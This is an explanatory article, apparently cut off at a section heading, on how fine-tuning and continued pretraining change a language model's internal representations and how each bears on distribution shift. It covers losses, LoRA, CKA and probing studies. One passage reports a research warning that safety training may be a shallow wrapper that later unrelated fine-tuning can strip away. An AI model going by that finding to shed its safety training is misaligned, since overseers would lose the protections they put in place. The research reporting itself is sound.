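# Fine-tuning or continued pretraining: how deeply each changes a language model, and which one distribution shift requires

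## What are fine-tuning, continued pretraining and distribution shift?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict text from a very large and varied collection, a phase called pretraining. This produces a general model, so people who want to use it on legal contracts, hospital notes or a company's own records often train it further. The two main ways to do this are fine-tuning and continued pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the model on a comparatively small set of examples of a task, such as questions paired with good answers. Continued pretraining keeps training the model to predict raw text, now on a large body of writing from the new field.

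A large change inside a language model might be useless or harmful to its performance on unfamiliar text, and a small change might be enough. So even if fine-tuning only adjusts the surface of a model and continued pretraining reworks it, as one might guess, a model that has to cope with unfamiliar text may not need continued pretraining. Checking how deeply each method changes a model, or how well the model then performs, requires fairly precise terms, partly because researchers use the word "fine-tuning" for quite different things.

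### Tokens, layers and loss

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the usual design as a chain of three parts. An embedding layer looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table. A stack of hidden layers then transforms these vectors, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input. Finally, a prediction layer converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers inside these layers. The vector that a layer computes for a token or a text is its representation at that layer, so a model with 12 hidden layers computes 12 successive representations of the same sentence.

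An example from *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) shows why the later representations matter. The embedding table returns the same vector for "dog" in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". The model can only distinguish biter from bitten in its hidden layers, which combine information from different positions.

Training also requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is. For language models this is almost always the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. *A Tutorial on the Pretrain-Finetune Paradigm for Natural Language Processing* (2024) works through an example where that probability is 0.2, so the loss is −log(0.2), or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. The loss would be 0.22 at a probability of 0.8 and zero at a probability of 1. An algorithm called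 an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. The average loss on text held out from training is called the validation loss, and most of the experiments on adaptation report it in some form.

What varies is which tokens the model has to predict, and from what. Most current models use next-token prediction. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how to keep training language models, write the loss as

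L(next) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position t. In "the early bird catches the worm", the model predicts "bird" from "the early", then "catches" from "the early bird", and so on.

Much of the older evidence comes from a different family of models, which began with *BERT* (2018). These models learn by masked-token prediction, in which the training program hides a random set of tokens and the model predicts them from the text on both sides.

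L(masked) = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(xₜ | the text with M hidden), summed over the t in M

According to *RoBERTa* (2019), which reworked BERT's training recipe, BERT's procedure selects 15% of the tokens, then replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which the mask covers everything to the right of the current position. The values of the two losses are not comparable, because filling a gap with context on both sides is easier than predicting what comes next. A masked loss of 1.3 and a next-token loss of 3 do not show which model is better.

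Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a prompt and a desired answer. The program joins the two into one sequence and usually counts only the answer:

L(SFT) = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with mₜ = 1 for answer tokens and 0 for all others

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open instruction datasets, uses this 0/1 mask. The prompt still serves as context, but its tokens don't count toward the loss. Some people drop this convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction tokens too, except the fixed markers of the prompt template. If every mₜ is 1, the formula is the next-token loss again, apart from the division by T.

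The losses differ more with BERT-style models, where fine-tuning commonly adds a new output layer that assigns a label to the whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The fine-tuning loss is still a cross-entropy, but over a handful of labels, and a 300-word review yields a single prediction to learn from.

### The same training on different data

For models that predict the next token, fine-tuning and continued pretraining can be the same program run on different files. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents a widely used training tool that accepts either raw text or prompt–answer pairs and uses the same cross-entropy loss and optimiser for both. For pairs, the loss includes only the answer by default, but changing one setting adds the prompt. Someone who uses this "supervised fine-tuning" tool to train a model on a few billion tokens of medical papers is doing continued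 pretraining.

Pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning differ mainly in their data, beginning with the amount. Leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, and the datasets used after pretraining are far smaller. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) describes two standard fine-tuning sets for BERT, one of about 433,000 sentence pairs and the other of about 100,000 questions. Continued pretraining uses hundreds of millions to many billions of tokens.

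The two kinds of data also differ in breadth and format. A collection of chemistry papers includes definitions, procedures, arguments and asides that nobody chose with one task in mind, while a question set covers only what its designers thought to ask. Raw text also provides a training target at every token, but a labelled example may provide only a few words or one label.

These are differences of degree, which makes experiments comparing the two methods hard to interpret. If continued pretraining changes a model's representations more than fine-tuning does, the cause might be the raw text, or it might be that the run was a thousand times longer or took larger steps. We can attribute the difference to the kind of training only if the experiment kept length and step size roughly equal, and few experiments do this.

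Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues named two kinds of continued pretraining in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020). Domain-adaptive pretraining uses a large corpus from the target domain, such as millions of biomedical papers. Task-adaptive pretraining uses only the texts of the task's training set, with the labels removed, so training with a pretraining loss does not always involve a large corpus.

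Midtraining is the newer term. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as a phase between pretraining and the final task training that mixes specialised text with general text. It is normally shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. One of their mixtures is 20% program code and 80% ordinary web text. They treat continued pretraining as the limiting case, in which the mixture contains no general text. Replay is the practice of mixing some general text back into later training to limit forgetting. Continued pretraining with a good deal of replay is therefore nearly the same as midtraining, and the label often depends on who ran the training and when in the schedule they ran it.

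"Finetuning" causes the most confusion because papers use it for different kinds of training. In Merchant and colleagues' paper, it means supervised training on labelled tasks. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, it means training only on a corpus of about 300 million tokens of raw text (chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs), repeated until the loss on held-out text stops falling. Liu and colleagues would call this complete switch to domain text "continued pretraining". The DatologyAI experiments therefore compare when in training to introduce raw domain text, and they do not address question-and-answer fine-tuning, despite what the paper's title may suggest.

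### Which weights move

How many weights the training updates is a separate choice from the choice of data. "Full fine-tuning" means, in spite of the name, training that updates all of a model's weights on whatever data, and by that definition continued pretraining is usually a case of it. The best-known alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

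W′ = W + γAB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is d × r and B is r × k. The user picks a small rank r, and γ is a fixed scaling constant. (Hu and colleagues swap the names A and B, write the product as BA, and set γ to α/r, where α is a constant.) Either A or B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add γAB into W and run the model at its original speed.

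A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices A and B each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Thinking Machines apply the same calculation to every weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and get about 3 million trained numbers at rank 1.

Hu and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that the weight change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". This hypothesis concerns the form of the change, not its size. At rank 16, the added term can shift a matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions, but the formula doesn't limit how far it shifts the output along them. A run that trains 0.8% of the parameters may therefore still change the model's representations a great deal, and the only way to find out is to measure them.

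### Kinds of distribution shift

In this field, a domain is a body of text with a shared subject, genre, language or period. Researchers treat it as a probability distribution, in which some sentences are more likely than others. Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a model was trained on and the texts people use it on. The term covers several situations that need different remedies.

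The most visible kind of distribution shift is a change of style or vocabulary. Hospital discharge notes abbreviate drug names and omit verbs, so a model trained on web pages may give them a low probability even where it has the medical knowledge. A shift can also introduce new facts. A product manual can be written in ordinary English and still consist largely of part numbers that no web page contains. When the task is new, the text may be entirely familiar but the desired output changes, for example from the next sentence of a review to a verdict on it.

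Changes over time are a mixture of these. Chen and colleagues list new knowledge, concepts, events and linguistic usages among the reasons why no single training set stays complete. Some old answers also become false. For example, a model trained before an election can wrongly answer "Who leads this country?" after it, even though the question closely matches its training data.

Simple measures of distance between corpora capture only part of distribution shift. Liu and colleagues measure the similarity of two datasets by the frequencies of single tokens. This score easily separates Python code from web prose, but it would hardly detect the difference between two years of the same newspaper, where the vocabulary is stable but the facts have changed.

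A further distinction applies to all of these kinds of shift. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call a shift in-support if every input from the new distribution could reasonably have come from the old one, and out-of-support if some could not. Their experiments use images, not text. Suppose 90% of the cats in a set of training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the proportions reverse when the classifier is used. The shift is in-support because the training set already contained every kind of new photograph, but a classifier that relied on the background will do badly. If the training photographs were all taken in daytime and the new ones at night, the shift is out-of-support, and the classifier has to extrapolate.

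Both kinds of shift can occur in text. A classifier of film reviews might be trained on data in which nearly all reviews of horror films are negative. It would face an in-support shift on a site where horror fans write the reviews, and an out-of-support shift on reviews in a language missing from its training data.

The border between inputs inside and outside a distribution's support is rarely clean. For natural image collections, Cohen-Wang and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, use it to estimate how likely each new picture would have been under the old distribution, and divide the collection accordingly. Drawing the border takes even more judgment for text, because almost every long passage is new as a string of tokens, so support must refer to something coarser, such as topics and constructions. Whether an input is in support also depends on which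 training data is meant. A legal question may be far outside the support of a small fine-tuning set but well inside that of the pretraining corpus. That possibility is a large part of why people expect a model fine-tuned on narrow data to work beyond it.

### Three tests of an adapted model

Suppose a team adapts a model to the notes of one hospital. Testing it on held-out notes from the same hospital measures performance in the target domain. Testing it on notes from a hospital not used in the adaptation measures performance on an unseen distribution. The team can also check for forgetting by testing the model on general web text, the original distribution. Liu and colleagues define forgetting as the loss on the pretraining distribution after the further training minus the loss before it, and they measure it on held-out pages from C4, a large web corpus.

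Many papers report one number for the adaptation data and one for general text. Liu and colleagues give the loss on the fine-tuning dataset and on C4. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* gives the loss on the specialised corpus and on Dolma, the general corpus used to pretrain its models. These pairs show what a model gained on the adaptation data and what it lost of its earlier ability, but not how it performs on a new source such as the second hospital. A model could improve on the first hospital's notes, hold steady on web text, and still get worse on the second hospital's notes because it had learned the first one's private abbreviations. Evidence that a method helps with distribution shift in the demanding sense has to come from a source left out of the adaptation data, and such evidence is scarcer than the number of papers on adaptation would suggest.

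### Measuring change inside the model

Researchers have a few standard methods for measuring how far the representations have moved, and each misses different kinds of change. Test scores do not measure this movement.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech, from a layer's frozen representations. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer. Running the same probe before and after fine-tuning shows whether the information survived. A probe needs a baseline, because a classifier can learn a surprising amount by itself. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore repeat their test on a network whose hidden layers have random weights. With trained embeddings and a trained output layer, this network still scores about 25 out of 100 at finding who did what in a sentence, and only the margin above that score can count as knowledge from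 pretraining. As Merchant and colleagues note, a model's predictions may not depend on information that a probe can find, and a probe for syntax will not detect changes unrelated to syntax.

Layer freezing measures how much change a task requires. The experimenter freezes some layers, fine-tunes the rest and compares the score with that of full fine-tuning. If freezing the lowest eight layers of a 12-layer model does not lower the score, the task did not require those layers to change. Full fine-tuning may well change them anyway, so the change a task requires can be less than the change that ordinary training produces. The extreme case is linear probing, where everything except the final layer stays frozen.

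Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method from neuroscience that needs no labels. Merchant and colleagues pass the same 5,000 tokens through the original and the fine-tuned model, compute how similar every pair of tokens is within each model, and then correlate the two sets of similarities. A high correlation means that tokens that were close together before fine-tuning are still close together, even if every vector has changed.

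The most common score now is centred kernel alignment, CKA, in the linear form that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Put the representations of n inputs from one model in the rows of a matrix X, and those of the same inputs from the other model in the rows of Y. Subtract from each column its mean. Then

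CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum of products of matching entries in the two similarity tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which makes CKA a near relative of RSA. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

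A small example shows how CKA behaves. Let X have the four rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its columns already have mean zero, and XᵀX is the 2 × 2 matrix with 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, whose norm is √32 ≈ 5.66. If Y keeps only the first column of X, then YᵀX = (4, 0), its squared norm is 16, and YᵀY = 4. CKA is then 16 / (5.66 × 4) ≈ 0.71, even though Y has lost half of the information in X. If Y is instead a rotation of X, every entry may differ, but the distances between the four points are the same, and CKA is 32 / (5.66 × 5.66) = 1.

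Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling. They did not extend this to every invertible linear map, because a score with that property is the same for any two full-rank representations once the width reaches the number of inputs. CKA can therefore change when no information is lost. Stretching the second column of X by a factor of 3 lowers CKA to 0.78, even though a following layer could undo the stretch. CKA can also miss a loss of information. If the second column had entries only a tenth as large as the first, deleting it would leave CKA at 0.99995. The score mainly reflects the directions in which representations vary most, so it may barely change when a small direction that the model's output depends on is removed.

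Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations also score above zero on CKA, by an amount that grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For independent Gaussian noise, the score is roughly d / (n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. At a width of 768, the width of the smaller BERT models, pure noise scores about 0.6 with 500 inputs and about 0.13 with 5,000. Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling the rows of Y many times, so that the inputs no longer match, and rescaling the real score against the shuffled ones. They also find that scores are inflated further when studies search all pairs of layers and report the best match. Comparing a layer with its own earlier state involves no such search, but a CKA of 0.5 after fine-tuning is still hard to interpret without knowing the number of inputs.

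## How far does fine-tuning change a model's representations?

The first close measurements came from BERT, where fine-tuning mostly changed the layers nearest the output. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer version separately on three tasks. In natural language inference, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, it marks the words of a passage that answer a question. In dependency parsing, it finds which word each word grammatically depends on, so that "red" attaches to "car" in "the red car stopped". The changes were roughly confined to the top layers for inference and question answering, as people often say of fine-tuning in general, but they reached lower layers for parsing.

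### What happened to BERT

Merchant and colleagues probed for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, phrase types and semantic roles (who did what to whom), and found that fine-tuning changed the scores little. The original model scored 97.5 out of 100 on the part-of-speech probe. Fine-tuning on inference lowered that by 0.2 points, and fine-tuning on question answering lowered it by 1.5. The largest loss was 2.9 points, on semantic roles after fine-tuning on question answering. A BERT with random weights scored 15 points below the original on the same probe. Two fine-tuning runs from the same starting model differ by about 0.7 points, and many of the losses are no bigger than that. The largest change was a 4.4-point gain in identifying phrase types after fine-tuning on parsing.

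Merchant and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how the model arranged tokens relative to one another before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on natural language inference, the second-to-last layer still correlated at 0.84 with the original. The question-answering model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model diverged as early as layers 4 and 5.

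The freezing experiments put the tasks in the same order. Accuracy on inference held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. Question answering got worse when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing scores fell with even fewer layers frozen. The parser did worse without the deeper changes, so they were not just a by-product of training.

It is less clear why parsing should need so much change. Merchant and colleagues suggest that a parser needs more layers to work out the tree structure of a sentence. Where the training signal enters probably matters too, since BERT's inference loss depends on a single summary token, while parsing requires an output for every word. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, found a similar split in BERT. Training on part-of-speech tagging, which labels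 each word, changed the higher layers strongly, whereas training to recognise paraphrases, which labels a pair of sentences, changed them less. Merchant and colleagues also trained their parser for 20 passes over its data, when three to five are usual for BERT, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

The most important result for distribution shift is that fine-tuning BERT for inference or question answering changed its representations mainly on text from the fine-tuning domain, and left them much like the original BERT's on other text. The similarity scores above come from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data. When Merchant and colleagues instead gave the models text from their own fine-tuning datasets, the representations had moved much further from the original. The results were similar for training and held-out examples, so the larger change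 was due to the kind of text and not to memorisation.

That could help or hurt a user with unfamiliar text. The model has kept its general representations, which should limit forgetting, but the improvements from fine-tuning may also fail to carry over to that text. RSA can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right.

### How labelled examples move apart

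RSA measures how much the arrangement changed but not how the change serves the task. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) examined where examples with different labels sit. Their method groups the representations into single-label clusters that span non-overlapping regions. A linear classifier can separate the labels if each label has one cluster, but a label scattered over many clusters requires a more complicated boundary.

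Fine-tuning greatly simplified the geometry of the smallest BERT, which has two layers. Part-of-speech tags formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 after it, but accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. In the 12-layer BERT, the labels of four of the five tasks were already linearly separable before fine-tuning, so training could have adjusted only the classifier on top. It still pushed the clusters further apart, in different directions and by different amounts, though the distances between clusters in the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their original values.

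Fine-tuning that moves clusters apart for one task can push them together for another. Zhou and Srikumar tested this on a task that sorts prepositions by meaning, for which the original 12-layer model supported 87.8% accuracy. Fine-tuning on that task raised accuracy to 89.6%, and fine-tuning on a closely related preposition task raised it to 88.5%. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered it to 83.2% and shrank the gaps around all 40 labels. This makes sense because a tagger should treat every preposition alike, whereas the preposition task requires telling them apart. The loss is larger than any in Merchant and colleagues' probes, and it shows that linguistic information survives fine-tuning on average but can be lost when two tasks have conflicting requirements.

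Fine-tuning also made the training examples less representative of new ones. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between labels in the training set and in the test set, then correlated the two sets of distances. For part-of-speech tagging in a four-layer BERT, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.72. For the preposition task, it fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and fine-tuning lowered test accuracy from 86.3% to 85.1%. This was the only drop in accuracy in their experiments, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. But the training and test sets came from the same source, and the gap would probably be wider on text from other sources.

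### Larger models, and which layers matter

The pattern seen in BERT largely holds in current models, which are hundreds of times larger and predict the next token. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of the open OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The average position of the representations also barely moved until the last five layers, where it shifted sharply.

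Unrelated representations can score well above zero, so a score of 0.94 indicates less similarity than it appears to. Zhao, Gong and colleagues averaged the tokens of each text into one vector and used 1,000 texts. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, independent noise would score about 0.80 by the formula of Gröger and colleagues. Real representations vary in far fewer directions than noise, so the score they would get by chance is probably lower, and the fall near the output is still informative. The averaging may also hide changes that affect only some tokens.

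Part of the change in the later layers probably comes from the form of the output. Merchant and colleagues noted that BERT's output layer was particularly sensitive to it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison from robotics, using versions of a robot-control model built on a language-model backbone. Switching from discrete action tokens to continuous movements reshaped the final third of the backbone and left the early and middle layers intact. Models with the same output format but different training tasks differed much less in their last layer. If text models behave similarly, much of the change near the output comes from learning how to answer, and little of it concerns the subject matter.

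Zhao, Gong and colleagues found that when only some layers can be trained, earlier layers are a better choice than the last ones. They divided each model into five equal blocks of layers and added LoRA to only some blocks, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 37.5% when they trained only the second block from the input, against 28% for standard LoRA across all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, against 19% for standard LoRA.

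The middle layers had a smaller advantage in the larger models, at 30% against 27% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 32% against 29% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The best block also varied between models, and picking the best of several configurations after seeing their scores overstates its advantage. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues swapped whole blocks between the base and fine-tuned models, scores on a general knowledge test changed by 0.001 to 0.003, which is too little to support a strong conclusion. The evidence that training only the first or last block works poorly is stronger than the evidence for exactly which block is best.

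Another reason the largest and most useful changes can occur in different layers is that an edit in one layer alters the representations in every layer above it, even if those layers keep their original weights. A similarity score at layer 30 therefore includes the effects of edits in lower layers, such as layer 10, and doesn't show which layers training edited.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five chat models on five datasets each, then restored small groups of neighbouring layers to their earlier weights and measured how much the test loss rose. The layers ranked similarly across datasets, with average rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.87 depending on the model. The layers that raised the loss most when restored tended to be those where representations shifted most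 from one layer to the next before this fine-tuning. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the largest shifts fall between layers 8 and 14. The relationship nearly vanished when they used shifts measured in the plain LLaMA-2-7B model, which lacks the chat training, so it may not help anyone choose layers in a freshly pretrained model.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, made the comparison between change and importance their main question. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. To find the parts that matter, they used edge attribution patching, which treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component into another.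 The method works in four steps:

1. Corrupt the input by removing what the task needs, such as the word "tedious" from a film review.
2. Record how much each component's activations change.
3. Multiply that change by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the correct answer's lead over its rivals is to the activation.
4. Rank the edges by the result and keep the top 400.

The gradient step only approximates an edge's effect, so Li and colleagues checked it by replacing the edges' signals with those from the corrupted input. Replacing the signals of the top 400 edges cut performance by 79% to 86%, while replacing those of 400 random edges cut it by 44% to 67%. The chosen edges clearly matter more, but the damage from replacing random ones suggests that performance doesn't depend only on a tiny circuit.

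Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than change was. Li and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a quantity is spread evenly across the layers and 0 if it is all in one. Importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, consistently below the score for changes in attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. Representations again changed most near the output, where CKA with the original model fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 in the last tenth of the layers, but those layers did not necessarily have the most important edges. Li and colleagues' central claim is that change and importance are weakly linked, but they give no coefficient for the link.

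The important components also helped explain damage to other tasks. Fine-tuning on one task generally worsened performance on a dissimilar one, especially when the two relied on the same components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components during training, performance on the second task improved by 2% to 84% in all nine combinations they report. This intervention is better evidence that the components affect performance than the correlations are. However, the models are small by current standards, and none of the tasks requires long reasoning.

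### A thin wrapper over old abilities

If fine-tuning leaves most of a model in place, an ability that seems to disappear may still be present. Testing this on a commercial language model is hard because nobody knows exactly which abilities it has. For *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore built small models with known abilities.

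In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, a model first learns to count how often certain letters, mostly "a", occur in a string. Fine-tuning then teaches it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurs exactly once more than "a", so the model can take a shortcut by counting "a" and adding one. They call this small added transformation a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g here adds 1.

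There is quite direct evidence that models learn such wrappers. When "b" had been rare in pretraining, removing only 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored its ability to count "a" and damaged its ability to count "b". A linear probe could also recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers, although the model no longer output it.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the models on the original task to see how quickly they recovered the old ability. When pretraining had included plenty of "b"s, the models could count "a" again within 100 to 1,000 steps. When "b" had been rare, recovery took about 3,000 steps, only somewhat fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model learning the skill for the first time.

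The results for more natural text are clearer. Jain and colleagues pretrained small models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. One version's rate of twists fell to 12%, then rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining and 69% after 300. A control model pretrained on stories without twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write a twist. Jain and colleagues warn that safety training may be a similar wrapper, which later fine-tuning on an unrelated task could remove.

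A wrapper can also explain failure on unseen text. The model that counts "a" and adds one is always right on its fine-tuning data, but wrong whenever the count of "b" is not one more than the count of "a". In the experiments, models whose pretraining data rarely included "b" did well only where the shortcut held. Models whose pretraining data frequently included "b" avoided the shortcut, as long as the fine-tuning data contained some exceptions to it. Success here depended on whether pretraining had supplied the right ability for fine-tuning to build on, not on the size of the internal change.

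The wrapper result has limits. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, and at the higher rate some models did change how they computed the answer. Their counting models also received a special token naming the task, which keeps abilities more separate than they are likely to be in a model trained on web text.

### Does fine-tuning only bring out what pretraining taught?

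Many researchers conclude more broadly from results like these that fine-tuning mainly elicits abilities the model already has, a view usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces it to *LIMA* (2023), where 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states this view especially firmly. It argues that 1,000 examples produce strong reasoning because they teach the model to write out reasoning it could already do, and it concludes that no later training can exceed what pretraining provides.

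Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more fine-tuning data, which would be odd if the ability were already there. The dispute is hard to settle while "ability" and "already there" remain vague, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measurable version. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

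C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain training examples, a LoRA adapter or a prompt, all of which count toward its length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use the pretrained model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound.

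Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of about 151 kilobytes could adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of these tasks. A model of 3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 6 gigabytes, roughly 40,000 times the size of such a program. But models that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best performance. After the developers' own post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level. So pretraining can make a level of performance possible while a large program is still needed to reach it, which partly supports the critics.

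BERT already held much of the information relevant to parsing. Before any fine-tuning, a probe could label the grammatical relation between two words with a score of 95.5, and fine-tuning on parsing raised this by only 0.2. Parsing still needed the most change of the three tasks, though it should have needed the least if elicitation always meant a shallow adjustment.

The parser may have learned something new. The gain of 4.4 points on phrase types supports this, as do the results of a separate probe for whole sentence trees, which improved from layer 5 onwards. But a model that already has the information for a task may still need extensive internal changes to use it. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, a short program can have large effects, much as a one-line prompt can change everything a model writes. The parsing result therefore counts against the idea that elicitation is always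 shallow, but it doesn't show how much of a parser's skill came from pretraining.

Even Jain and colleagues' toy models seem to contradict the stronger claim that fine-tuning cannot add abilities. Some models that had rarely been trained on "b" in pretraining learned to count it properly during fine-tuning, provided that the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. A more defensible claim is that fine-tuning at low learning rates on small datasets will usually reuse an existing ability that fits the data, even if it fits only by coincidence.

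### What similarity scores can miss

A high similarity score is therefore difficult to interpret. Activations can score high even when the features computed from them differ substantially. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model with 26 layers, on 2,000 inference examples. At layer 22, the activations before and after fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features was only 0.56. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for activations and 0.87 for features.

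A cosine of 0.96 doesn't show that little changed, because two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by about 28% of their length, which is enough for a meaningful change. The 0.56 probably overstates how much the model's processing changed. The autoencoder switches features on and off at a threshold, so a small movement near the threshold can register as a large one. It also learned its dictionary from the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one poorly.

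CKA's insensitivity to low-variance directions matters most near the output. Zhao, Gong and colleagues found that in the OLMo 2 models, a few directions came to hold most of the variance in roughly the last fifth of the layers, so a feature outside those directions could vanish there with hardly any effect on the CKA score. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) illustrates the problem in image models, where CKA captured the general trend over training but missed the varied ways individual features appeared and disappeared.

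A low CKA score can also mislead. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were trained to have low CKA with each other but still produced very similar output. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers set the CKA between layers to chosen values while barely changing the models' behaviour. These are extreme cases, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim at a CKA score. The survey also reports that in less artificial tests on BERT and on image models, CKA tracked changes in accuracy better than some older measures did. Even then, a drop in CKA means little without knowing how low CKA would be between two runs that differ only in their random seed.

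A CKA of 0.98 after fine-tuning on one hospital's notes could therefore mean that pretraining had already supplied every feature the notes require, so the model needed only a small change. It could also mean that the notes depend on distinctions the model never learned, and that fine-tuning produced a shortcut that works only at this hospital.

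## Does continued pretraining change representations more deeply?

Continued pretraining probably changes more of a model than fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning runs described above mostly altered the layers nearest the output. But no experiment shows that raw text is the reason. Continued pretraining usually has a different training objective, uses far more tokens, and updates every weight, whereas fine-tuning often uses LoRA. Any of these differences could deepen the change, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

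For models that predict the next token, the training objective is the least likely cause of any difference in depth, because fine-tuning and continued pretraining use nearly the same loss. The objectives differ much more for BERT-style models, which also provide the best evidence on whether the objective matters.

### What the training objective changes

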